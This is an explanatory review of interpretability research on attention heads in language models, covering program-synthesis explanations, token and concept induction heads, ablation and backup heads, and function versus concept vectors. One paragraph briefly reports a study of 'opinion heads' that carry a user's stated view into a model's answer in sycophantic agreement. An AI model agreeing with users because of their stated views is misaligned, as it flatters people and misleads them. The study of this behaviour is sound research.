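Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced descriptions in English with short computer programs. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 a head's strongest attention weights on some children's stories and asked it for Python code that would reproduce the pattern from the text alone. A program can take the head's place in the model, so it is easier to test than a sentence. They scored each program by its overlap with the real pattern:

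overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here A is the real attention weight for a pair of tokens, Â is the program's, and the sums run over all pairs. With the best available program for each head, overlap averaged 69 percent in GPT-2 small and 79 percent in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. However, for 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head.

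A program can also have high overlap with a head and still miss the interesting part of what the head does. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on a line break after a rhyming word. A program that always puts everything on the first token scores 0.9 / 1.1, or 82 percent, even though it ignores rhyme. This matters in practice because programs that attend mainly to the first token were the best fit for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs did no less damage than deleting them. Hayes and colleagues infer that most of these heads were contributing very little. The programs did better than deletion only when more heads were replaced.

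Labels taken from a chosen task have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that researchers typically pick a task, find the heads that matter for it and name the heads after it, which produces a crude list of types and hides how heads are related. One such name, "answer-selection head", is accurate for multiple-choice questions, but the head's strongest examples in ordinary text don't include any.

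Labelling a head from its strongest examples has the opposite problem. If a head is noticeably active at 10,000 tokens in a sample and a labeller reads the top 20, the label rests on 0.2 percent of those tokens. All 20 could come from one behaviour while a different one accounts for most of the other 9,980. Checking random samples that include weak activity would reveal many such errors, and researchers can write test sentences to find boundaries like the one at 1986. Both checks need a description specific enough to be proved wrong, and nobody yet has one for the answer-selection head.

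## Removing and transplanting heads that copy meaning

Someone who knows the language of a text can copy it a few words at a time, while someone who doesn't has to copy it letter by letter, without using its meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found evidence that language models copy text in both ways. In their account, ordinary induction heads, which they call token induction heads, repeat a text one token at a time. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name rather than its next token.

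### The "waxwing" experiment

One of their examples is "waxwing", a kind of bird, which takes up three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears for a second time, an ordinary induction head makes "ax" more likely. A head that carries the whole word should have an effect one step earlier. Before the second "w" has even appeared, its output should already contain something that will favour "ax" once "w" is there. Feucht and colleagues tested for this as follows:

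1. They wrote a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing" and a line break, then repeated the random tokens and added "w". The natural continuation is "ax".
2. They made a corrupted version by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens. "Waxwing" no longer appears, so the model has no reason to predict "ax".
3. They ran the model on the original and copied one head's output into the corrupted run, at the last random token before the final "w".
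4. They measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

The average increase over 1,024 names and terms, such as "Paul Chambers", is the head's concept-copying score:

concept-copying score = average of [P(second token, with the patch) − P(second token, without it)]

For the token-copying score, they put random tokens in place of the name and measured the probability of the next token instead of the one after it:

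token-copying score = average of [P(next token, with the patch) − P(next token, without it)]

They scored every head in four open models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b) on concept copying and token copying. The two scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and few heads ranked near the top on both. The best concept copiers were mostly in the early-middle layers, while the best token copiers were more scattered and more often in late layers.

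A head could also pass the test by copying several tokens at once, whatever they were. To check, Feucht and colleagues measured the heads' effect on the second token in random sequences. The largest effects were at most a third of those for names, so the heads probably don't copy arbitrary lists, but a head that carried the spelling of a familiar word as a single chunk would still pass. The effects are also small. The highest-scoring head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times the score of the next head. The scores help researchers choose heads to study, but the case that these heads carry meanings depends on what happens when researchers change many of them together.

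### Where the two kinds of head attend

Earlier research found that models collect information about a multi-token word at its last token, so a head that copies whole words should attend to that token. Llama-2-7b splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to copy the word, its token copiers attend to "window" and its concept copiers attend to "ane".

Feucht and colleagues measured how much every head attends to the next token and to the last token of a name. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector the head would read, which reduces the influence of tokens that get attention but contribute little. In Llama-2-7b, token-copying scores correlated with attention to the next token at 0.63. Concept-copying scores correlated with attention to the last token of a name at 0.44, so that attention accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in those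 scores.

Some heads copied both tokens and concepts. The third-best token copier in Llama-2-7b also often attended to the last token of a name, and the researchers suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the best concept copiers were token copiers earlier in training, so concept copiers may develop from token copiers. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

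### Removing each kind of head

To find out what the heads are for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that ended just before its tenth item. The second list might contain translations, synonyms or antonyms of the words, the same words in capitals, or exact copies. In another version, both lists consisted of random tokens. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the top heads of one kind with their averages over 1,024 ordinary documents. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows:

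| Task | Example | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | "neige" to "snow" | Little change | Large drop |
| Synonyms and antonyms | "messy" to "neat" | Little change | Large drop |
| Copying random tokens | "any insp" to "any insp" | Large drop | Little change |
| Copying English words | "coin" to "coin" | Little change | Little change |

This pattern is stronger evidence than a single ablation. General damage from removing the concept heads should also have impaired the copying of random tokens, and if translation were simply the harder task, it should have failed first whichever heads were removed. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because either set of heads can copy them.

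The results were less clear in the other models. In all four models, removing concept heads harmed tasks that depend on meaning more than it harmed copying tasks, but in OLMo it also reduced accuracy on random tokens. In Pythia, removing token heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms as well. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the others, so its two kinds of copying may not have fully separated. The models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the amount of training.

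Another possibility is that one set of heads just handles long words and the other short ones. The researchers repeated the experiment in Llama-2-7b with words of fixed length. Among single-token words, the two sets still had different effects, but the difference was smaller.

When asked to repeat whole passages, the models began to paraphrase once token-copying heads were removed. Llama-2-7b, with 32 of its 1,024 heads removed, shortened "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", the start of a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, to "I have reread my comments on his lines" and reworded the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line command.

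These are individual examples, and not all of them preserved the meaning. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b wrote a version of the code that did the same thing as the original. Pythia's version of the Nabokov sentence had the narrator agreeing with the comments, which the original doesn't mention. With the same number of heads removed, Pythia and OLMo reproduced no words from a vocabulary list. Paraphrase could also come partly from a model's general ability to continue a text on the same subject. Removing both kinds of head together would help show how much of it depends on the concept heads.

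### Transplanting a word into another language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should be usable in any language the model knows. To test this, Feucht and colleagues adapted an experiment from *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024). The original experiment copied whole residual-stream vectors from one translation prompt to another, while Feucht and colleagues copied only the outputs of selected heads.

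Feucht and colleagues had Llama-2-7b translate the Spanish "niño" ("child") into Italian in one prompt and a different word from Japanese into Chinese in another. When they copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from the first prompt into the second, the model often gave the Chinese word for "child", 孩子, as illustrated on the project's website. The copying had changed the word but not the language of the answer. In a different pair of prompts, copying the outputs of function-vector heads, which help a model carry out the task at hand, changed the language and left the word the same.

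This is much better evidence of meaning than the waxwing scores, because a head that carried the spelling of "niño" or its Italian translation would not have directly helped the model write Chinese. The same method worked in Llama-3-8b and with other combinations of languages, though better for some than for others.

The experiment shows that the rest of the model can use a vector from one language when writing in another. It doesn't show that the heads produce identical vectors for a word in every language, which was the researchers' original hypothesis. The vector might still contain traces of Spanish that later layers ignore. It might also be closer to English than to any other language, since Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the models' representations probably have an English bias.

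The test also doesn't distinguish between closely related concepts. "Niño" can mean "boy" as well as "child", while 孩子 can refer to a child of either sex. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained any of several listed translations or was part of one. This is reasonable for testing whether a meaning was transferred, but a comparison between a model's concepts and human ones has to examine the small differences in meaning that this scoring ignores.

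*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes "opinion heads" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which carry a user's stated view to the position where the model answers. The same heads were involved when the user described an answer without using any of its tokens, and none of the top ten met both of the usual criteria for an induction head. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) observed a model's heads on novels, without removing any, and found behaviour consistent with separate token and concept routes.

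### The concept lens

The weights of concept heads can also serve as a tool for reading the residual stream. Each head's W_OV picks out the information that the head would copy, so Feucht and colleagues added up these matrices for the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

L = W_OV(head 1) + W_OV(head 2) + … + W_OV(head 80)

Feucht and colleagues call L the concept lens. Multiplying a word's residual stream by L and then by the unembedding matrix gives a list of related tokens. For "cardinals", the list contained words about sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. A table computed from the weights alone, like the one MAPS uses, would have a single row for the word's last token, whichever kind of cardinal the text was about.

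In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) used the lens to revisit a well-known idea from word2vec, a 2013 method that assigns each word a vector. If the difference between the vectors for a capital and its country is the same for every country, then Athens − Greece + China should give Beijing. The researchers suspected this works poorly on a language model's residual stream because the stream also contains irrelevant information, such as how a word is spelled.

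An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose one number stands for the country, another for whether the word names a capital, and a third for something about its spelling:

| Word | Country | Capital | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Beijing | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Athens − Greece + China | 4 | 1 | 3 |

With all three numbers, the result is 3.0 away from Beijing but only 2.2 away from China, so the nearest word is wrong. Now suppose that the lens keeps the first two numbers and drops the third. In the two dimensions that are left, the sum is

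(1, 1) − (1, 0) + (4, 0) = (4, 1)

which is exactly Beijing, while China is at a distance of 1.

In the real experiment, Feucht, Wallace and Bau put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and recorded the residual stream at the word's last token. They then found which word in the task was nearest to the result of the arithmetic. This word was correct 80 percent of the time with the lens, compared with 47 percent with the raw vectors. For capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model did after seeing five examples. The lens also seems to need only a small part of the space, since accuracy did not fall when the researchers reduced L from 4,096 dimensions to the 256 with the largest singular values.

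The method fails on many other tasks, some for mathematical reasons. For opposites, it would require

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Relations in which many words share one answer have a similar problem. If "remember" and "rabbit" both lead to "R" by the same step, then their vectors must be the same too. Relations such as that between a national park and its state may be too complex to be encoded this way.

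Other failures are harder to explain. The concept lens did poorly on grammatical changes such as "code" to "coding", often returning one of the words in the sum instead of the right answer. A "token lens", made from the token heads, did better on these. Both lenses could turn singular nouns into plurals, but only the token lens worked for verbs, perhaps because the ending of a verb like "searches" has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens clearly beat a matrix that combined every head in the model.

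The results suggest that the concept heads read a part of the residual stream where some relations between words are fairly regular. This is relevant to the second test of likeness, whether a concept has the same relations to other concepts. But the regularity doesn't show that the model uses it. Word2vec's vectors have similar regularities, and word2vec has no attention heads. L also combines heads from different layers, so the model never multiplies a vector by this matrix. The transplant experiment is therefore better evidence of what the heads do.

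### Backup heads

To interpret any of the ablation results, we have to assume that what a model loses shows what the removed heads did. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave an early reason to doubt this. It traced how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John with the recipient's name. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Other heads use their output to steer the attention of three "name movers" away from "John", and the name movers then copy the remaining name.

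When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 percent. Eight other heads promoted "Mary" instead. Four of these "backup name movers" had already behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended to both names or mainly to "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with a different set-up. Removing the name movers lowered the difference between the logits for the right and wrong names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times the combined damage of removing each separately. Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup that does nothing in the normal model can look exactly like an irrelevant component until the main heads are gone. Their method therefore measures each head's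 importance before and after removing the main heads, and looks for heads whose importance grows.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups came from dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that models compensate for the loss of many heads in the later layers on ordinary text, though usually only in part.

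The large drops in the table occurred despite any compensation by other heads, so they are good evidence that the removed heads matter. The entries that say "little change" are weaker evidence that the removed heads play no role. For example, concept heads might normally help to copy random tokens, with other heads taking over when the concept heads are removed.

It is also disputed whether backups really take over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many such components were pushing against the main signal all along, and that removing the signal merely releases them. They had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the judgement. Instead of removing this signal, they changed its strength, λ, in steps from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the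 opposite answer). For most of the later components they studied, the contribution to the answer followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the component's fixed response to it. Of 81 components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of those 68, γ was negative, so they contribute more as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. In the circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

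The measurements by Gong and colleagues fit this account but don't prove it. If removing the name movers corresponds to λ = 0, then an "own" of 1.68 and a γ of −1.11 would give the observed values of 0.57 before removal and 1.68 after. A head that switches on only when the signal disappears could give the same two numbers. Intermediate strengths are more informative. Ahmad and colleagues tested them, but used several models only for true-or-false judgements. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew gradually as they removed more name movers. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similar gradual increase in Pythia-410M as the model's first ten retrieval heads are removed.

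When a model's answer survives the removal of a head, a spare head may have taken over, in which case the model may have two copies of the same ability. The answer can also survive without a second copy, because a head that was suppressing it now suppresses it less. Claims about the model's concepts depend on which of these happened.

The circuit for Mary and John also supports the suggestion from the ACC++ traces that the model can find the right name without representing who receives something. The heads select the name that occurs only once. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small gave the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

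### What to put in a missing head's place

To remove a head, researchers replace its output with something else. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later components may depend on the head's usual output even when that output carries no information about the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* that zeros can take a model far outside its normal range. They prefer averages or outputs from other inputs, which usually keep the model closer to that range.

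Replacing a head's output with an average removes only the information that varies among the texts used to compute that average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so the heads could still signal that a name was due. Feucht and colleagues averaged over random documents, which also removes whatever distinguishes a vocabulary list from other text. Removing the concept heads might therefore have harmed translation by removing the signal that a translation was due. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because transplanting the concept heads' output changed the word but not the language.

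A head's average output can also be a value that later components never normally receive. For example, if a head always outputs either 1 or −1, its average may be 0. Ahmad and colleagues show that replacing a value with its average can even strengthen the signal the replacement is supposed to remove. Suppose a neuron has a value of 0.9 for a true statement and 1.1 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 1.0. If its average over all statements is 0.7, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 leaves the neuron three times as far from neutral as before. On their scale this is a λ of 3, meaning three times the normal signal. The error can be large whenever the two values are close together, even if the average is neutral across the dataset.

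Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a head's output with the constant that harms the model's predictions least. A simpler precaution is to repeat an experiment with a different replacement, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does with zeros and averages. The transplants in the dual-route study provide another check, because they use outputs that the heads actually produced, though on a different prompt.

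### Parallel mechanisms and human understanding

Even a perfect ablation might reveal only one of several mechanisms behind an answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models normally combine several mechanisms and that this makes their understanding very different from ours. To add 36 and 59, one of Anthropic's Claude models combines a mechanism that puts the total near 92 with others that work out its final digits. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it uses one pathway that favours sports in general and another that links Jordan to basketball. A small model trained on the board game Othello seems to rely on many narrow rules, some of which apply only to a particular square.

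Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with a long tradition in philosophy that associates deep understanding with explaining many facts by a few principles. They argue that people need such principles because nobody can hold a thousand separate rules in working memory. A language model has no such limit and can manage with a large collection of rough rules. They still allow that models may understand something, because the preference for simplicity may reflect human limitations and need not apply to every kind of understanding.

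One reply is that people have parallel mechanisms too. The dual-route study takes its name from a theory of reading in which one route converts letters into sounds and another goes straight from a familiar word to its meaning. Brain injuries can damage one route and leave the other working. Feucht and colleagues cite a patient who read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school", and they compare these errors to the way Llama-2-7b paraphrases text without its token heads. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes similar pairs of routes, one based on memory and one on rules, in theories of perception, language and reasoning.

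The reply shows that parallel mechanisms aren't foreign to human thought. It also exposes a weak step in the argument from working memory. Working memory limits what people can consciously keep in mind, but not how many processes their brains can run at once, and a reader doesn't have to hold either route in it. Comparing a scientist's stated principles with a model's internal mechanisms therefore exaggerates the difference. It would be fairer to compare the model's mechanisms with those in the scientist's brain, which may be just as untidy.

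However, the two routes each handle a large part of a language, so they are much broader than rules for single squares on an Othello board. A model's concepts should be judged by how widely each mechanism applies and whether the mechanisms agree in unfamiliar cases. The concept heads do fairly well by this standard, because the same heads contribute to translation, synonyms and antonyms, and their outputs can be used in several languages.

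## Whether a head represents the same relation in every format

A model with a general concept of opposites should represent the relation between "hot" and "cold" in much the same way whether the prompt is in English or French, and whether it is an open question or a multiple-choice test. Concept induction heads do something like this for single words, because the model can use their output in several languages. A relation such as "opposite of" is more abstract, since it applies to thousands of words. Researchers have used two methods to find heads that represent relations, and the methods select almost entirely different heads.

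### Function vectors

A language model can often infer a task from a few examples. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", the natural continuation is "dirty", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used activation patching to find the heads that carry the task from the examples to the place where the model answers:

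1. They ran the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task and recorded each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", and the examples no longer showed any relation.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.
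4. They averaged this effect over many tasks and selected the heads with the highest averages.
5. For each task, they added up the selected heads' average outputs from step 1.

This sum is the task's function vector. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, it combined ten heads, which mostly attended to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues then gave the model a word with no examples and added the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and that of Llama 2 70B from 8 to 84 percent. (These figures cover only questions that the model could answer after ten examples.)

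Several results suggested that the vector encodes the task's concept. It worked in text unlike the prompts it came from. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave the opposite of x in 0.3 percent of cases without the vector for opposites and 68 percent with it. The vector was also more than a list of likely answers. Multiplying the vector for opposites by the unembedding matrix gave words such as "negate" and "counterpart", but a vector built to match its top 100 words produced opposites 5 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the original.

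Function vectors could also be added and subtracted. Given a list of countries, the vector for "capital of the last country" should equal the vectors for "capital of the first country" plus "copy the last item" minus "copy the first item". This combined vector gave the right capital in 60 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent for the vector extracted from examples of the task itself. But for translating the last word of a list into French, the combined vector was right only 6 percent of the time.

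Todd and colleagues also tried 20 other layouts for the examples, and the vectors still worked in most of them. But the layouts differed only in labels and punctuation. The model always had to write the answer itself, so these tests could not show whether the vectors would be the same for multiple-choice questions.

### Representational similarity analysis

The second method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience, where it is hard to tell which cells in one brain correspond to which in another. It compares two systems by which stimuli produce similar responses in each, so, as *Representational geometry* explains, their units don't have to be matched. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic tool, a square table with a row and a column for each stimulus. Each entry is the difference between the responses to two stimuli.

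Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, applied the method to attention heads. Their stimuli were prompts, and their tables contained cosine similarities between a head's outputs, so higher numbers mean that the head treats two prompts as more alike. Here is an invented head with four prompts:

| | Opposites, open | Opposites, multiple choice | Categories, open | Categories, multiple choice |
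|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, open | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Opposites, multiple choice | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Categories, open | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Categories, multiple choice | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The table is symmetric, so only the six numbers below the diagonal matter. To score the head, the researchers compare these numbers with a second list, which has a 1 for each pair of prompts about the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the order of one list matches the order of the other. The two same-relation pairs have the highest similarities, 0.8 and 0.7, so the head scores 0.83, the maximum for this example. If the 1s mark pairs in the same format instead, the score is 0, so this head groups prompts by relation and not by format. If the second and third prompts changed places in the table, the two scores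 would be reversed.

Opiełka and colleagues ranked every head by its score for relations and added up the outputs of the highest-scoring ones. They call the sum a concept vector.

### Seven relations in three formats

The seven relations were opposites, synonyms, categories (apple to fruit), causes and effects (rain to wet), translations, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Opiełka and colleagues wrote 50 prompts for each relation in each format, or 1,050 in all, and gave them to two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5. They also used all three formats to select heads by patching, whereas Todd and colleagues had used only open questions.

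In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped prompts by format. For the same relation, the vectors from open and multiple-choice prompts were nearly perpendicular. Vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, although the prompts covered all seven relations. The grouping remained when the model had to write out the chosen option instead of its letter, so answering with a letter rather than a word does not fully explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by relation and slightly by format.

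Opiełka and colleagues then counted the heads that both methods had selected. The last column here gives the overlap to expect if the two rankings were unrelated, which follows from the number of heads in each model:

| Model | Shared heads in the top 5 | In the top 20 | In the top 100 | Expected in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
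| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The heads that do most to produce the answer therefore differ from the ones that represent the relation most consistently. The two groups overlap more further down the rankings. The two top-100 lists share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, and in the smaller models they share more than a quarter of their heads. The two kinds of head are also in similar layers.

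### What happens to "salty"

To compare the effects of the two vectors, the researchers wrote prompts that mixed two tasks. Each prompt had three pairs of opposites, then two translations from English into French, then a new word. Models usually continued with a translation. When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 percent to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2 percent to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector for opposites from one of the three formats. The tokens that gained most, in percentage points, were as follows:

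| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | "(" +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector from French questions carried both the relation and the language, since "su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The vector from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model open a bracket, as it would before an answer such as "(d)". This fits the transplant experiments, in which function-vector heads changed only the language of the answer.

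Function vectors from Spanish questions pushed the larger models towards French almost as strongly as those from French questions, so they seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language. By contrast, in a version of the test that mixed Spanish opposites with translations into English, a concept vector from English questions favoured the Spanish opposite, such as "muerto" ("dead") for "vivo" ("alive"). The vector supplied the relation, while the prompt determined the language.

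Across the seven relations, function vectors usually had larger effects when they came from the same format as the test. Concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on the source format. Opiełka and colleagues measured this consistency by comparing the model's predictions after adding vectors from two different formats, and concept vectors scored higher in all four models. That measure favours weak vectors, because a vector with no effect would be perfectly consistent. The "salty" example is more convincing, since the concept vectors changed the prediction substantially and in the same direction each time.

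Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples. The researchers suggest that the vectors can amplify a relation already in the prompt but can't introduce one. In Llama 3.1 70B, both kinds of vector combined five heads, whereas Todd and colleagues had used 100 for a model of that size. The researchers also added the vectors to the residual stream at ten times their normal size. The results show what later layers can do with these vectors, which may differ from what they do with the heads' ordinary output.

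### What perpendicular vectors leave open

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "opposites in multiple-choice form", and not simply "opposites". They reason that if the vectors for two formats contained a shared concept in a simple linear form, cosine similarity should reveal it. But a shared part can be present and still have little effect on the similarity. Suppose a vector has four numbers, which stand for "write a word", "choose an option", "opposites" and "categories":

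- opposites, open question: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- opposites, multiple choice: (0, 3, 1, 0)
- categories, open question: (3, 0, 0, 1)

The first two vectors represent opposites in the same way, but their cosine similarity is only 0.1. The first and third represent different relations and have a similarity of 0.9. These numbers are close to the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B. If real function vectors are like this, subtracting the average vector for each format would reveal the part they share across formats.

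*From Stories to Features* (2026) gives some reason to think this could work. Across 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, changing the prompt's format moved the concept vectors mainly in a few shared directions, and ten of these accounted for 71 to 75 percent of the movement. However, the study constructs its vectors differently, so the result may not apply to sums of selected heads.

Another experiment by Opiełka and colleagues suggests that part of the representation is shared across formats. They took heads' average outputs from one format and patched them into shuffled prompts in another. With outputs from multiple-choice questions, the strongest head raised the probability of the right answer to open English questions by 0.23 on average, so its output must contain information about the relation that the model can use in both formats. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was only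 0.02. None of the top five concept-vector heads was among the five most effective heads for any combination of formats. The evidence that concept-vector heads have little effect on their own is therefore stronger than the evidence that function vectors contain no common concept.

Other evidence suggests that the angle between two vectors is a poor guide to their effects. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks in six models, using vectors from the whole residual stream instead of selected heads. Each task had eight English wordings, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors for opposites produced the right answer 74 percent of the time, whether or not the prompt used the wording they came from. Cosine similarity explained at most about 1 percent of the variation in success beyond what the task explained. All these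 prompts required the model to write an answer, so the results don't contradict the multiple-choice findings, but they weaken the inference that perpendicular vectors represent different concepts.

The choice of heads is separate evidence, and an independent study agrees with Opiełka and colleagues on it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors built from written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with vectors built from examples. The top 20 heads for each type of vector had only 4 in common in Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B. In most of the models, adding both vectors worked better than adding one, which could mean that they carry different information. But in some cases, adding the same vector twice helped about as much. Davidson and colleagues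 point out that their method did not find a common representation, but that this does not prove none exists.

The way heads are selected can also produce a small overlap. Adler and colleagues chose heads by how far their output on a task differs from its usual average. For one group of tasks, only two of their ten heads were also in the list from patching, although both lists produced working function vectors.

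### A conceptual subspace

Another study from February 2026, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gives abstract structure a larger role. Xu, Zhang and colleagues had models name everyday objects from descriptions. A prompt contained examples such as "a small guitar having four strings ⇒ ukulele", followed by a new description and an arrow. Llama 3.1 70B named 75 percent of the objects correctly after one example and 88 percent after 24.

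The researchers recorded the residual stream at the final arrow. They then looked for directions in which the objects were arranged in the same way in every layer from 38 to 79. These directions formed a subspace with 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions, which they call the conceptual subspace. As they added examples, the arrangement of objects in this subspace became more alike across different sets of examples. They tested whether the model uses the subspace in four ways:

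| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Corrupt part of the prompt, then restore only the part of the residual stream in the subspace | Recovered up to 91 percent of the lost performance when the example descriptions were wrong, 88 percent when the example words were wrong and 98 percent when the new description was wrong |
| Remove the subspace | In the worst layers, cut the probability of the right word to roughly a third |
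| Remove everything except the subspace | Little change, except in the last layers |
| Take the difference between two objects under one set of examples and add it under another set | Shifted the prediction from one object to the other, almost as strongly as a difference from the same set |

Random subspaces of the same size had much weaker effects when the researchers restored, removed or transferred them.

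Attention heads appear to build this structure. When the examples were corrupted, the heads that mattered were in layers 17 to 40. They attended to the descriptions, arrows and words in the examples, and much of their output lay in the subspace. After about layer 40, the important heads attended mostly to the new description. The last few heads seemed to help turn the result into a specific token.

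The first three tests are less informative about abstraction than they seem. The researchers chose the subspace because it distinguishes the objects, so it probably contains the identity of the answer. If so, restoring it would restore the answer regardless of how the model had produced it. The fourth test is better evidence because it shows that the arrangement of objects under one set of examples can be used under another. But the researchers first had to fit a rotation between the two sets, and the format was always a description followed by a word. The results were similar for opposites and capitals in Llama 3.1 70B, but weaker in smaller models. In Qwen 2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual one.

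Both studies found structure that is stable under some changes to the prompt, and heads around the middle of the model or earlier that help produce it. They differ on whether that structure drives the answer. Xu and colleagues report that it is central to the model's predictions, while Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads with the most stable representations contribute little to the answer.

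The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the studies measured different things. The conceptual subspace mainly records which object or word the answer is, while concept vectors record which relation connects a question to its answer. Switching to a new set of examples also changes the prompt less than switching to multiple choice. Finally, Xu and colleagues changed a large part of the residual stream, which many heads contribute to, while activation patching changed one head at a time. It would help to repeat the transfer test between open and multiple-choice questions, and to check how much of the concept-vector heads' output lies in the subspace.

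### Representing a relation and acting on it

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect the relation so that the function-vector heads can carry out the task, or that they might be a backup that normally does little. Patching single heads can't distinguish these possibilities if several heads detect the same relation. Researchers could instead remove the concept-vector heads together and see whether the output of the function-vector heads changes.

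The choice of method affects which concepts researchers find in a model. A search for stable representations may find a recognisable concept, such as "opposites", that has little influence on the model's answers. Heads chosen for their influence may instead carry a mixture, such as "opposites, in French", for which people have no single concept. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier version of the research, gives an example of the first case. Concept vectors sometimes matched the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong, though some of the questions may have had more than one good answer.

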